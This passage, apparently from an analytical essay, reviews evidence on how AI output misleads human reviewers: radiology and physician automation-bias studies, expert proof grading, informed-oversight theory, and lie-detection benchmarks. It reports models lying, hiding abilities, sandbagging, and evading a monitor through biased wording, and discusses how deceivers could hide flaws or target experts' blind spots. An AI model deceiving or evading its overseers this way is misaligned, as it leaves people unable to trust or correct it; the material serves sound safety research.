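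The real-world objection is less reassuring for the engineer, though, because a supervisor can't ignore a report the way a voter can ignore a text message. Hackenburg and colleagues list the people who audit AI systems among those whose judgement a misaligned system might try to influence. They explain the AI's advantage by its ability to rapidly supply more claims than the other side can match. That explanation could also apply to a reviewer with an hour to approve a long technical report, but they tested it on survey participants discussing public policy. Testing it on reviewers would mean giving them the log, a deadline and a mixture of true and false reports, then counting how many false ones they approve.

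## The case for testing on subject experts

Professionals check much of the work in which a false statement could do serious damage. For example, radiologists sign off on scan readings, and engineers approve changes to control systems. Researchers who test on subject experts argue that these professionals should judge the AI's statements, because any falsehood they catch is stopped there. If a misleading account of a mammogram convinces most survey participants but no radiologists, it will seldom harm a patient whose scan a radiologist must read.

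Testing only on the public could also miss a danger to experts. As in the invented hospital example, the system that misleads lay raters less can mislead physicians more.

The argument assumes that expertise protects people against false claims from an AI system. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, where researchers have given wrong advice to people with different amounts of experience.

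### Wrong advice for novices and veterans

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists had to give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category beside each image and believed that it came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

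| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Veterans were less than three percentage points more accurate than novices when the system's advice was right, but almost 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. A test in which the system is nearly always right would therefore make the two groups look about equally accurate. But even the veterans misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

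These figures don't measure how much harm the wrong advice did. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with readers working without AI, so part of each drop may have come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The ten correct suggestions at the start also encouraged trust, which makes the experiment less like ordinary practice, though a deceptive system could gain its users' trust in the same way.

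*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in twenty brain scans, reading each scan once with commercial detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had raised a false alarm in ten of the scans. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely flagged spot as certainly clear in 63.3% of readings without the software and 23.3% with it. For the moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which could be chance. For the three very experienced neuroradiologists, it was 63.3% both times.

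This result is the strongest support for the view that expertise protects, but it rests on three people and thirty readings. The software also helped the novices, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

Experts also don't always act on their beliefs. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Evaluators would score them as misled if they counted only what experts order, but not if they asked what experts believe. The patient might get the unnecessary scan in either case.

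Experts may be less well protected against omissions. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small, and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors. Still, the AI had made no false statement that the readers could have caught, and they seem to have taken the absence of a flag as reassurance.

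### When the advice comes with reasons

Mammography software outputs a category or a mark on an image. A language model can also produce an argument for its diagnosis, which gives a physician more to check and may also persuade them.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels from recent trainees to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five real cases of rare blood disease, first from the admission record alone, then after seeing ten candidate diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally after seeing the model's reasoning. The trainees and the senior doctors from other specialties improved so much that the differences between the four groups were no longer statistically significant. The haematologists, who had scored high at the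 start, did not improve significantly.

When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning did not help. Yu and colleagues conclude that flawed output often misleads physicians, but their measure can't establish that because it groups unchanged answers with worse ones. A doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis and keeps it after seeing ten more wrong ones has received no help, but hasn't been misled. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio of 46 and a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800. It pools all 28 physicians, so it can't be used to compare how well specialists and non-specialists resisted flawed output.

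*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one image. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, errors included, in one of three formats. The table shows how often a radiologist's answer matched the model's when the model was wrong.

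| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with working alone | Matched the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. The ranked list resembles the way physicians are taught to think, and they repeated the model's mistake most often with that format.

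The comparison is weaker than it looks because the wrong diagnoses came from partly different patients. GPT-4 was wrong on seven of the twenty cases in the ranked format, five in the plain format and four in the step-by-step format. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake unaided, but counting matching answers treats them as having followed the model. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Their result therefore doesn't flatly contradict the blood-disease study's, and whether seeing the model's reasoning helps experts remains an open question.

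A randomised trial in Pakistan came closest to giving experts a controlled amount of false information. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) compared physicians who received error-free model advice with those who received erroneous advice. According to Sánchez, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could consult the model or ignore it. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average accuracies of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with erroneous advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a university talk, reports a drop of 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment.

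Those averages cover all six cases. If the three untouched cases were unaffected, the whole 11.6-point difference came from the other three, where accuracy fell by about 23 points. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison group had correct advice, so the drop again combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below it.

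Experts can also err by rejecting good advice. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions, but they did not test either explanation. If physicians did dismiss correct suggestions, experts may resist wrong advice partly because they resist advice in general, and an evaluator who measured only the false acceptance rate could mistake that for skill.

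### Mathematicians and almost-correct proofs

A proof suits this kind of test unusually well because everything that bears on its correctness is on the page. But unless someone has translated it into a form a computer can check, it has to be followed line by line by a trained reader.

For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five AI models had written for 272 problems at the advanced undergraduate or beginning graduate level. They recruited 48 graders with doctoral training in mathematics or theoretical computer science and gave each grader problems only from fields they publish in. Wherever possible, two experts graded each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed small gaps in exposition but no gaps in logic.

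The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Many of the proofs they failed were nearly correct. In analysis, for example, some well-organised arguments confused two notions of convergence, which is easy to miss because the surrounding steps are sound. In one algorithms problem, a model assumed without justification that a graph was finite, which allowed its induction to terminate.

Seven language models graded the same proofs. Every model for which Gonzalez and colleagues report the figure passed many of the proofs that experts had failed, from 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate of 72.2% made it seem to agree best with the experts, but its balanced accuracy against their grades was only 74%. Two of the models also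 gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

Expertise made the human graders more generous in some fields. In complex analysis, several models marked down correct proofs for omitting steps that any specialist would fill in, while the experts accepted those proofs. Knowing which gaps matter helps a judge accept true claims as well as reject false ones.

These are strong reasons to involve an expert, but the study used the experts' grades as the answer key, so it can't show how many flawed proofs the experts missed.

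*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment at ETH Zurich in which graders did not know that any of the work came from an AI. The researchers removed telltale formatting from solutions by GPT-4o and o1-preview, then mixed them with well over a hundred student submissions to each of two take-home exams. GPT-4o failed and o1-preview passed, and the graders marked unjustified claims and misleading arguments in both models' work. Both models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because the graders had no reason to suspect a machine and caught those errors through their knowledge of the subject.

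### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

Tests on experts often mix knowledge of the subject with knowledge of AI, though a person can have either without the other. A cardiologist, for example, may never have used a chatbot.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied subject knowledge among non-professionals. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and the researchers had instructed a model to defend them persuasively. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

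| What the participant relied on | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who relied on their own knowledge could, but almost entirely because they trusted the right answers more; both groups rated the wrong answers about the same. Some of the second group presumably held the wrong belief already, and recognising a correct answer may itself lead people to say they relied on knowledge. So this doesn't show that teaching people the subject would make them reject more falsehoods.

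The explanations that worked best cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, much as a specialist would. Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones on medical and biological questions (5.10 against 4.76), but less on mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). A professional might see through a fabricated statistic that impresses an outsider, or might be reassured by a style they read every day. Fan, Zhang and Yuan leave testing professionals to later work. They also had too few AI experts and too few people completely unfamiliar with AI to say whether familiarity with it made a difference.

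*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the effect of teaching people about AI. The 274 participants, all American adults, either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the reply that a reward system would prefer. They also saw how such training can produce emotional and personalised appeals. Everyone then met an AI agent that asked for a charitable donation, tried to extract money for no stated purpose, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

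The exercise reduced the odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58). If half of the people who watched the video gave in, about 37% of those who did the exercise would. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. No real money changed hands. Participants who did the exercise scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but their scores did not explain their resistance, so it isn't clear what they learned that helped.

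It also isn't clear that they became better judges. Fan, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion fell in the honest scenarios as well as the malicious one, which looks more like general wariness than discernment. Among people who paid, those who had done the exercise gave more to the charity and less to the swindler, which suggests some discernment. But these differences are only descriptive and leave out everyone who refused to pay.

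Physicians who had taken the much longer course in the Pakistani trial were still misled by planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. KAUST describes another trial in which structured AI-literacy training raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Training may teach doctors to make better use of a model that is usually right without teaching them to notice when it is wrong.

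There is also reason to doubt that experts are misled because they lack knowledge of AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If people defer to advice whenever they are unsure, learning how language models work addresses only part of the problem. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, but they were not checking anyone's professional work.

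### Too few experts, too little time

Hiring experts as judges is expensive. The grading for *QEDBENCH* took more than 1,000 hours, and developers had released newer models by the time it was published. Studies of physicians are small for the same reason. Four of those described above had 9, 27, 28 and 44 participants, while Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 members of the public. Having each expert judge many cases helps to measure those particular experts precisely, but it doesn't make a sample of three neuroradiologists representative of the profession.

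Defenders of testing on experts can answer that a small sample of experts is more useful than a large sample of the public. That is true if expertise changes which system looks more misleading. If expertise only lowers error rates without changing that ranking, a developer could compare systems on the public and save the experts for a final check. Finding out which is the case for a given subject requires testing both groups on the same material at least once.

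Time is a harder problem, because experts in an experiment may be more careful than experts at work. A thousand hours for 1,300 proofs is roughly 45 minutes each. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study took about two and a half minutes per scan unaided, and just under two with the software. Yu and colleagues note that outpatient doctors in large Chinese hospitals often see nearly 100 patients a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each over eight hours. Untimed experts are a good source of correct labels, but an experiment that uses experts as stand-ins for working professionals will make a system look less dangerous than it is unless they get the deadline they would face at work.

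Experts also disagree, which makes it harder to say when one of them has been misled. In the aneurysm study, two senior neuroradiologists agreed on all twenty scans, and the researchers used their consensus as the truth. But the very experienced readers, working without the software, did not rate the false-alarm spots as certainly clear in more than a third of readings. The most definitive test, an X-ray examination of the arteries with injected dye, was available for only one patient. Part of the apparent error may therefore be reasonable doubt. An unaided control condition accounts for much of this, since experts' existing doubts show up there too, but it can't correct for mistakes in the consensus.

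### Honest errors and deliberate deception

Radiologists learn from years of practice what tumours look like, but not how to deal with a colleague who wants them to miss one. Experts are used to advice that is sometimes mistaken, and existing studies mostly test them on that kind of advice.

| Study | Judges | Where the false claims came from |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Researchers chose wrong categories and gave no argument for them |
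| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | Genuine mistakes by commercial software |
| Yu and colleagues | 28 physicians | Genuine mistakes by a language model |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Genuine mistakes by a language model |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 44 physicians | Researchers planted errors in a language model's advice |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 48 mathematical graders | Genuine mistakes in proofs |
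| Fan, Zhang and Yuan | 205 people, not recruited as professionals | A model under instructions to defend wrong answers persuasively |

The last of these studies is the only one in which a model tried to make people believe something false, and it did not test professionals. In two others, the researchers deliberately supplied false advice, but they chose the errors because they would matter clinically, not because a physician would be unlikely to notice them.

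A model makes honest mistakes wherever it is weak. Half of the aneurysm software's false alarms, for instance, were at loops in normal vessels, which an experienced neuroradiologist has seen many times. A system trying to mislead neuroradiologists would do better to make false claims where they themselves tend to err. Mistaken reasoning may also reveal the mistake, which may be why radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses less than a third of the time. A model that deliberately argues for a wrong answer could hide the flaw in its reasoning.

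For these reasons, experts' error rates on honest mistakes probably understate how often a capable deceiver would succeed. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because some of the study designs tend to raise error rates. The mammography experiment gave wrong advice at a very high rate after a run of perfect suggestions, and few hospitals would keep using a product that was wrong on 30% of cases. No simple correction can convert 45.5% accuracy under wrong suggestions into a false acceptance rate for a deceptive system.

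All the professionals in these studies also had the evidence. The radiologists could look at the scan, and the mathematicians had the whole proof. People who supervise AI systems often get only a report, so they are in the same position as the cardiologist who had not seen the trial's results table.

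## The case for an overseer who knows what the system knows

With the results table open, the cardiologist would have rejected the false mortality claim at once. An informed overseer likewise has the facts the system has and, in the strict version, knows whatever the system knows that bears on the verdict. The argument for this standard goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who posed the "informed oversight problem" in 2016. Christiano was thinking about training, in which an overseer scores a system's actions and the system learns to do whatever scores well. If the system knows something relevant that the overseer doesn't, it can learn to do bad work that the overseer scores highly.

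In Christiano's example, a system has to produce an original work of art but instead copies an existing picture with some changes. The system needs only one picture to copy, but the overseer would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. Being much smarter than the system would help the overseer compare two pictures, but it could still give the copy full marks because it wouldn't know which picture the system had used.

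The overseer would do better to watch the system at work. If the system looked up the picture in an external memory, the overseer could detect the copying from a record of its searches. If it had memorised the picture during training, the record would contain no sign of this, and the overseer would need a way to find the picture in the model's parameters. Even seeing everything the system sees may not be enough. Christiano also considers an agent that defends a computer from attackers. An overseer could watch every bit that crosses the connection and learn almost nothing, because dangerous traffic can look harmless to anyone who can't interpret it.

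Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, puts the problem more formally. A system A produces an output y with real value U(y), and an overseer B gives it a score, B(y). If A can't foresee any errors in the score, A does best by producing work of real value. But it is hard to ensure that A can't foresee errors, even when B is smarter than A, because A's reasoning in choosing y may include steps that B never considers.

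Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and A must fill in some of the squares so that the rest can still be completed. A solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of its solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions differ from A's, so B can't tell whether A's squares are part of a complete solution.

A can settle the matter by showing B the rest of the grid. Arbital also gives an example where A can't do this. B wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages, but can't detect such messages. A could prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but no short proof can show that a picture contains none. A therefore can't clear itself when it is honest, and has no reason to reveal a message it has hidden.

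Christiano argues that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that much intelligent behaviour may depend on such actions. An overseer that refused to approve anything it didn't understand would have to reject them all. In an evaluation, it would have a low false acceptance rate but poor balanced accuracy.

### How much the overseer has to know

Christiano later tried to define how much an overseer must know. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he proposed that the overseer should "epistemically dominate" the system. Roughly, this means that someone who could see what each of them believed would always rely on the overseer's beliefs, because the overseer had already taken account of everything useful in the system's.

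The definition starts with the overseer's beliefs, which Christiano finds by asking. That works only if the overseer answers honestly.

The system might not report its beliefs honestly, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring them from its behavior. If we assume a chess program is trying to win, its moves show which positions it considers strong. If we assume it is trying to play like a human, the same moves show what it expects humans to do. The overseer has to be better informed than the system under every interpretation, including the odd ones.

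Christiano judges whether the overseer is better informed than the system by asking whom a third party would trust. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a drug reduces deaths, and the system thinks there is a 70% chance. If the overseer is better informed, or "dominates" the system, an observer who learns both figures will settle on about 10%. This test doesn't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, which is impossible because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient has never smoked will lower the estimated chance of lung cancer, which makes the estimate less accurate if the patient has it.

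In symbols, the overseer's beliefs 𝔼¹ dominate the system's beliefs 𝔼², from the point of view of an observer with beliefs 𝔼, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In the example, X is 1 if the drug reduces deaths and 0 if it doesn't, and Φ is the fact that the overseer says 10% and the system 70%. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, knowing Φ, expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, nothing the observer learns about the system's beliefs is a reason to depart from the overseer's.

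Christiano illustrates this with a system that proposes a computer design containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. If the backdoor will work, an overseer who dominates the system knows about it. The system could still succeed by luck if it relies on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Domination only means that the observer has no reason to expect that luck. If someone tries many systems and keeps one that fools the overseer, the overseer has to dominate the whole selection process as well.

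The definition also depends on the observer. Christiano notes that a procedure judged by Alice can't meet the standard from his point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. A company's engineers could therefore conclude that their overseer dominates their AI system, while a customer who knows something they don't could reasonably disagree.

A commenter on the post objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its behaviour without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano partly answers this by insisting on every reasonable interpretation, but concedes that he has not said precisely which interpretations are reasonable.

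He also raises a more practical objection himself, that an overseer who starts out better informed won't necessarily stay that way. Once the system begins to reason about a task, it can reach conclusions that the overseer has not. Training makes this worse because it searches a vast number of possible parameter settings for ones that perform well, and those settings may rely on patterns that nobody has described. For instance, an image classifier may have learned that a particular curve usually appears in pictures of dogs, and an overseer with the same pictures would still have to discover this.

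Christiano proposed making the overseer stronger as the system gets stronger. Each system would have its own overseer, slightly more powerful than the system and with access to its training data and perhaps its internal workings. He listed several possible designs, including debates whose participants train jointly with the system. He did not think any of the practical versions would meet the standard without further ideas.

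### False statements and lies

Evaluators who can't build this overseer can still approximate it, for example by giving a judge the facts. In the AgentDecept study, the judging model read the full record of each run. This is enough to decide whether a statement is false, but deciding whether it is a lie also requires knowing what the system believed.

The drug trial shows why. Suppose that in each case below the system says that the drug cut deaths by a third.

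| What the trial found | What the system believes | Is the statement false? | Does it contradict the system's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths hardly changed | Deaths hardly changed | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths hardly changed | Deaths fell by a third | Yes | No |
| Deaths fell by a third | Deaths hardly changed | No | Yes |
| Deaths fell by a third | Deaths fell by a third | No | No |

A judge who has only the results table can't tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth.

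Ren and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to keep these cases apart. The evaluator first asks a model a question in a neutral setting to establish what it believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to deceive, such as a job representing a celebrity with a criminal conviction. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model fails the honesty test, whether or not either answer is true. A separate accuracy score compares the model's belief with the facts. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

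In some MASK scenarios, the prompt itself supplies the fact. In one, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, but its manager would rather it talk about a packaging defect. When a customer asks whether the recall was about safety, a model that blames the packaging contradicts a fact stated in the prompt.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, using MASK scenarios and others of their own. Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1% of cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6% and the larger GPT-OSS-120B in 41.7%. But the setting mattered more than the size of the model. Every model lied more than 76% of the time in the scenarios designed to make it hide an ability, and less than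 about 32% of the time in those designed to make it agree with a mistaken user. A benchmark's overall lie rate therefore depends heavily on its mix of scenarios.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the labels. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers automatically, for example by checking whether a model moved towards the user's opinion after hearing it. They then gave GPT-5 the transcripts with all the background information, and about a quarter of the labels changed. Many of the changed labels involved agreement with the user. Adding an opinion to a question sometimes makes a model change its answer at random, in either direction, so counting every change towards the user as flattery mislabels random changes as lies.

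GPT-5's labels are also uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues compared them with one human annotator's labels on about ten examples of each kind. GPT-5 and the annotator agreed on every case of flattery, but on only 70% of the cases in which a model misreported its reasoning. The instructions also prohibited GPT-5 from inferring intent, but their list of lies included "deliberately" leaving out important information, which GPT-5 couldn't identify without inferring intent.

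### The shortage of labelled deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that better instructions would not remove the underlying difficulty. They consider how to test a detector that would warn overseers when an AI system is strategically deceiving them, meaning that it is trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They say no adequate collection exists and give three reasons why it is hard to create one.

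It is possible to mislead others without planning to. A stick insect's body shape fools predators. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs does think about what the opponent believes, and would stop if the opponent were sure to call. AI systems can also mislead with or without considering what people believe. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

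Experiments can help to distinguish a habit from a plan, though they take work. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded a bias towards applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have worked out how to get past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its reader and see whether its summaries change. If they don't, that suggests a habit, as it does when a dog keeps whining at an owner who looks plainly sceptical.

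Role-play is another source of doubt. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president its word that the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. MASK counts the answer as dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character's lie, as a novelist does, rather than lying itself.

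Smith and colleagues therefore asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts real developers had written. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. This doesn't establish that the models recognized the scenarios as artificial while answering them, because the question itself may have raised that possibility.

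Some apparent deception may also be an attempt to follow awkward instructions. In one test, the prompt contains a hazardous biology question, a statement that a correct answer would help the user do harm, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model that wanted to fool the user would not have revealed.

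The remaining difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to talk it out of this. By contrast, models playing MASK characters almost always gave their real identity when the researchers told them to stop role-playing. Gemini may therefore have sincerely believed that it was Qwen. MASK and similar tests assume that a belief measured in one conversation persists into the next, so if the second prompt changes the belief, they record an honest mistake as a lie.

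Observers can usually work out what a person or animal believes from its behaviour because they know roughly what it wants. A dog that runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. Researchers don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything, or what it believes. A chatbot also does nothing except talk, so when it contradicts itself, researchers can't use its actions to tell which statement it believed.

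Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. All of them help, but none is sufficient.

| Approach | What it offers | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model knows are false | Examples are easier to produce, and researchers needn't establish intent | They still have to establish belief |
| Read the model's written reasoning | The model may state its intention outright | It misses any deception that the model doesn't write down |
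| Train a belief into the model | Researchers choose the belief | They have to check that the model really holds it, and implausible ones often fail to take |
| Study agents doing realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | Misleading behaviour has more possible explanations |
| Train a detector on simple cases and hope it works on harder ones | This has often succeeded elsewhere in machine learning | Without harder cases, nobody can check |

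This argument is a serious problem for evaluations that claim a model lied or schemed. It matters much less when measuring how often people accept false reports, because that depends only on whether the reports are true and whether people accept them. If a reviewer approves a report of tests that never took place, the reviewer is wrong whether the system planned the deception, was playing a role or repeated a habit. Smith and colleagues say that developers can often fix unplanned deception by measuring the behaviour and adjusting training. They concentrate on strategic deception because a system that knows about the measurement may try to defeat it.

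### When a judge shares the system's knowledge

Despite these problems, some judges have detected lies very well. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by language models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, an AI research group that led for most of the contest, described its methods in a retrospective in August. The final results used AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

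EleutherAI's main detector read only the transcripts and used a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as its judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote that reply as a plain list of claims and decided whether the reply was honest. The detector scored 0.926 on average, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the score only to 0.945. One of the two validation datasets was easy, since the organisers' transcript-reading judge had scored 0.961 on it. On the other, the organisers' judge scored about 0.56, little better than chance, while EleutherAI's scored about 0.88.

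The judge could do this partly because it knew many of the same things as the models it was judging. EleutherAI tested this explanation with replies that contained no clues. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each. They kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the others.

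Three judges from different model families scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on these identical replies. Qwen's ability to answer a question correctly was an even better guide to whether Gemma could, with a score of about 0.82. When the researchers looked separately at the questions a judge could answer and those it couldn't, they found no significant ability to spot the lies in either group. The two models' knowledge gaps overlapped heavily. When one didn't know an answer, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% for questions overall.

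A small model can come close to being an informed overseer where its knowledge overlaps with the system's. It loses this advantage when the system reports something it has just learned, such as the result of an experiment it ran that morning. EleutherAI noticed this while using AI agents for its own research, where a misleading report might depend on how an agent weighed the evidence. The group doubts that a weaker judge would help much in such cases. Agents can also mislead by leaving things out, which may leave no false claim to check.

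The contest's definition of lying also made some cases easier, because it included any statement that a model believed to be false. One model correctly said that Ankara is in Turkey, announced that it would now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then said that Ankara is in Luxembourg. This met the definition, even though the model hid nothing.

Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors trained on labelled lies can also do poorly on other kinds of lie. They trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied in a transcript. On the kinds of lie used in training, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than an untrained model. Training on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle pictures made of text characters helped to detect deliberately weak chess moves, which also involve hiding an ability. Training on factual lies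 did not help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each scenario looked like rather than what the lies had in common.

In some cases the models may have had no hidden knowledge to report. In one setting, earlier examples taught a model that a star marked the correct option. The model then chose a wrong option with a star beside it and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this a lie about the model's reasoning, but they acknowledge that the part of the process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the real cause of the choice. If so, the detector was trained to report something it couldn't know.

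Qwen3-235B did far better without any special training, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 at identifying its own lies from simple prompts. But GPT-5 supplied the labels in the main experiments, so such a score measures how well a model agrees with GPT-5's reading of the transcripts and can't detect mistakes the two models share.

### A standard that nobody meets

The obvious objection to the informed overseer is that no such overseer exists. People can't know everything that a more capable system knows, and Smith and colleagues suggest that some questions about a current model's beliefs may have no definite answer. The hospital in the invented example would also learn little about its own staff from results obtained with an ideal overseer.

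Supporters can reply that evaluators need the informed overseer as a standard to measure against. Calculating the evaluation error, J_obs(π) − J(π), requires at least an estimate of J(π), the score from someone who sees everything. For selected tasks, researchers can estimate J(π) by keeping and scoring a full record, then showing an ordinary reviewer only part of it. The difference between the two scores shows how much the reviewer missed.

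This reply is convincing for false statements. If the better-informed judge also overlooks some of them, the measured difference will usually be too small, so researchers can treat it as a minimum. A measured lie rate, however, can be too high because role-play was counted as lying, or too low because some deception left no trace in the record. No one knows which error is larger, so researchers can't treat the rate as a minimum or a maximum.

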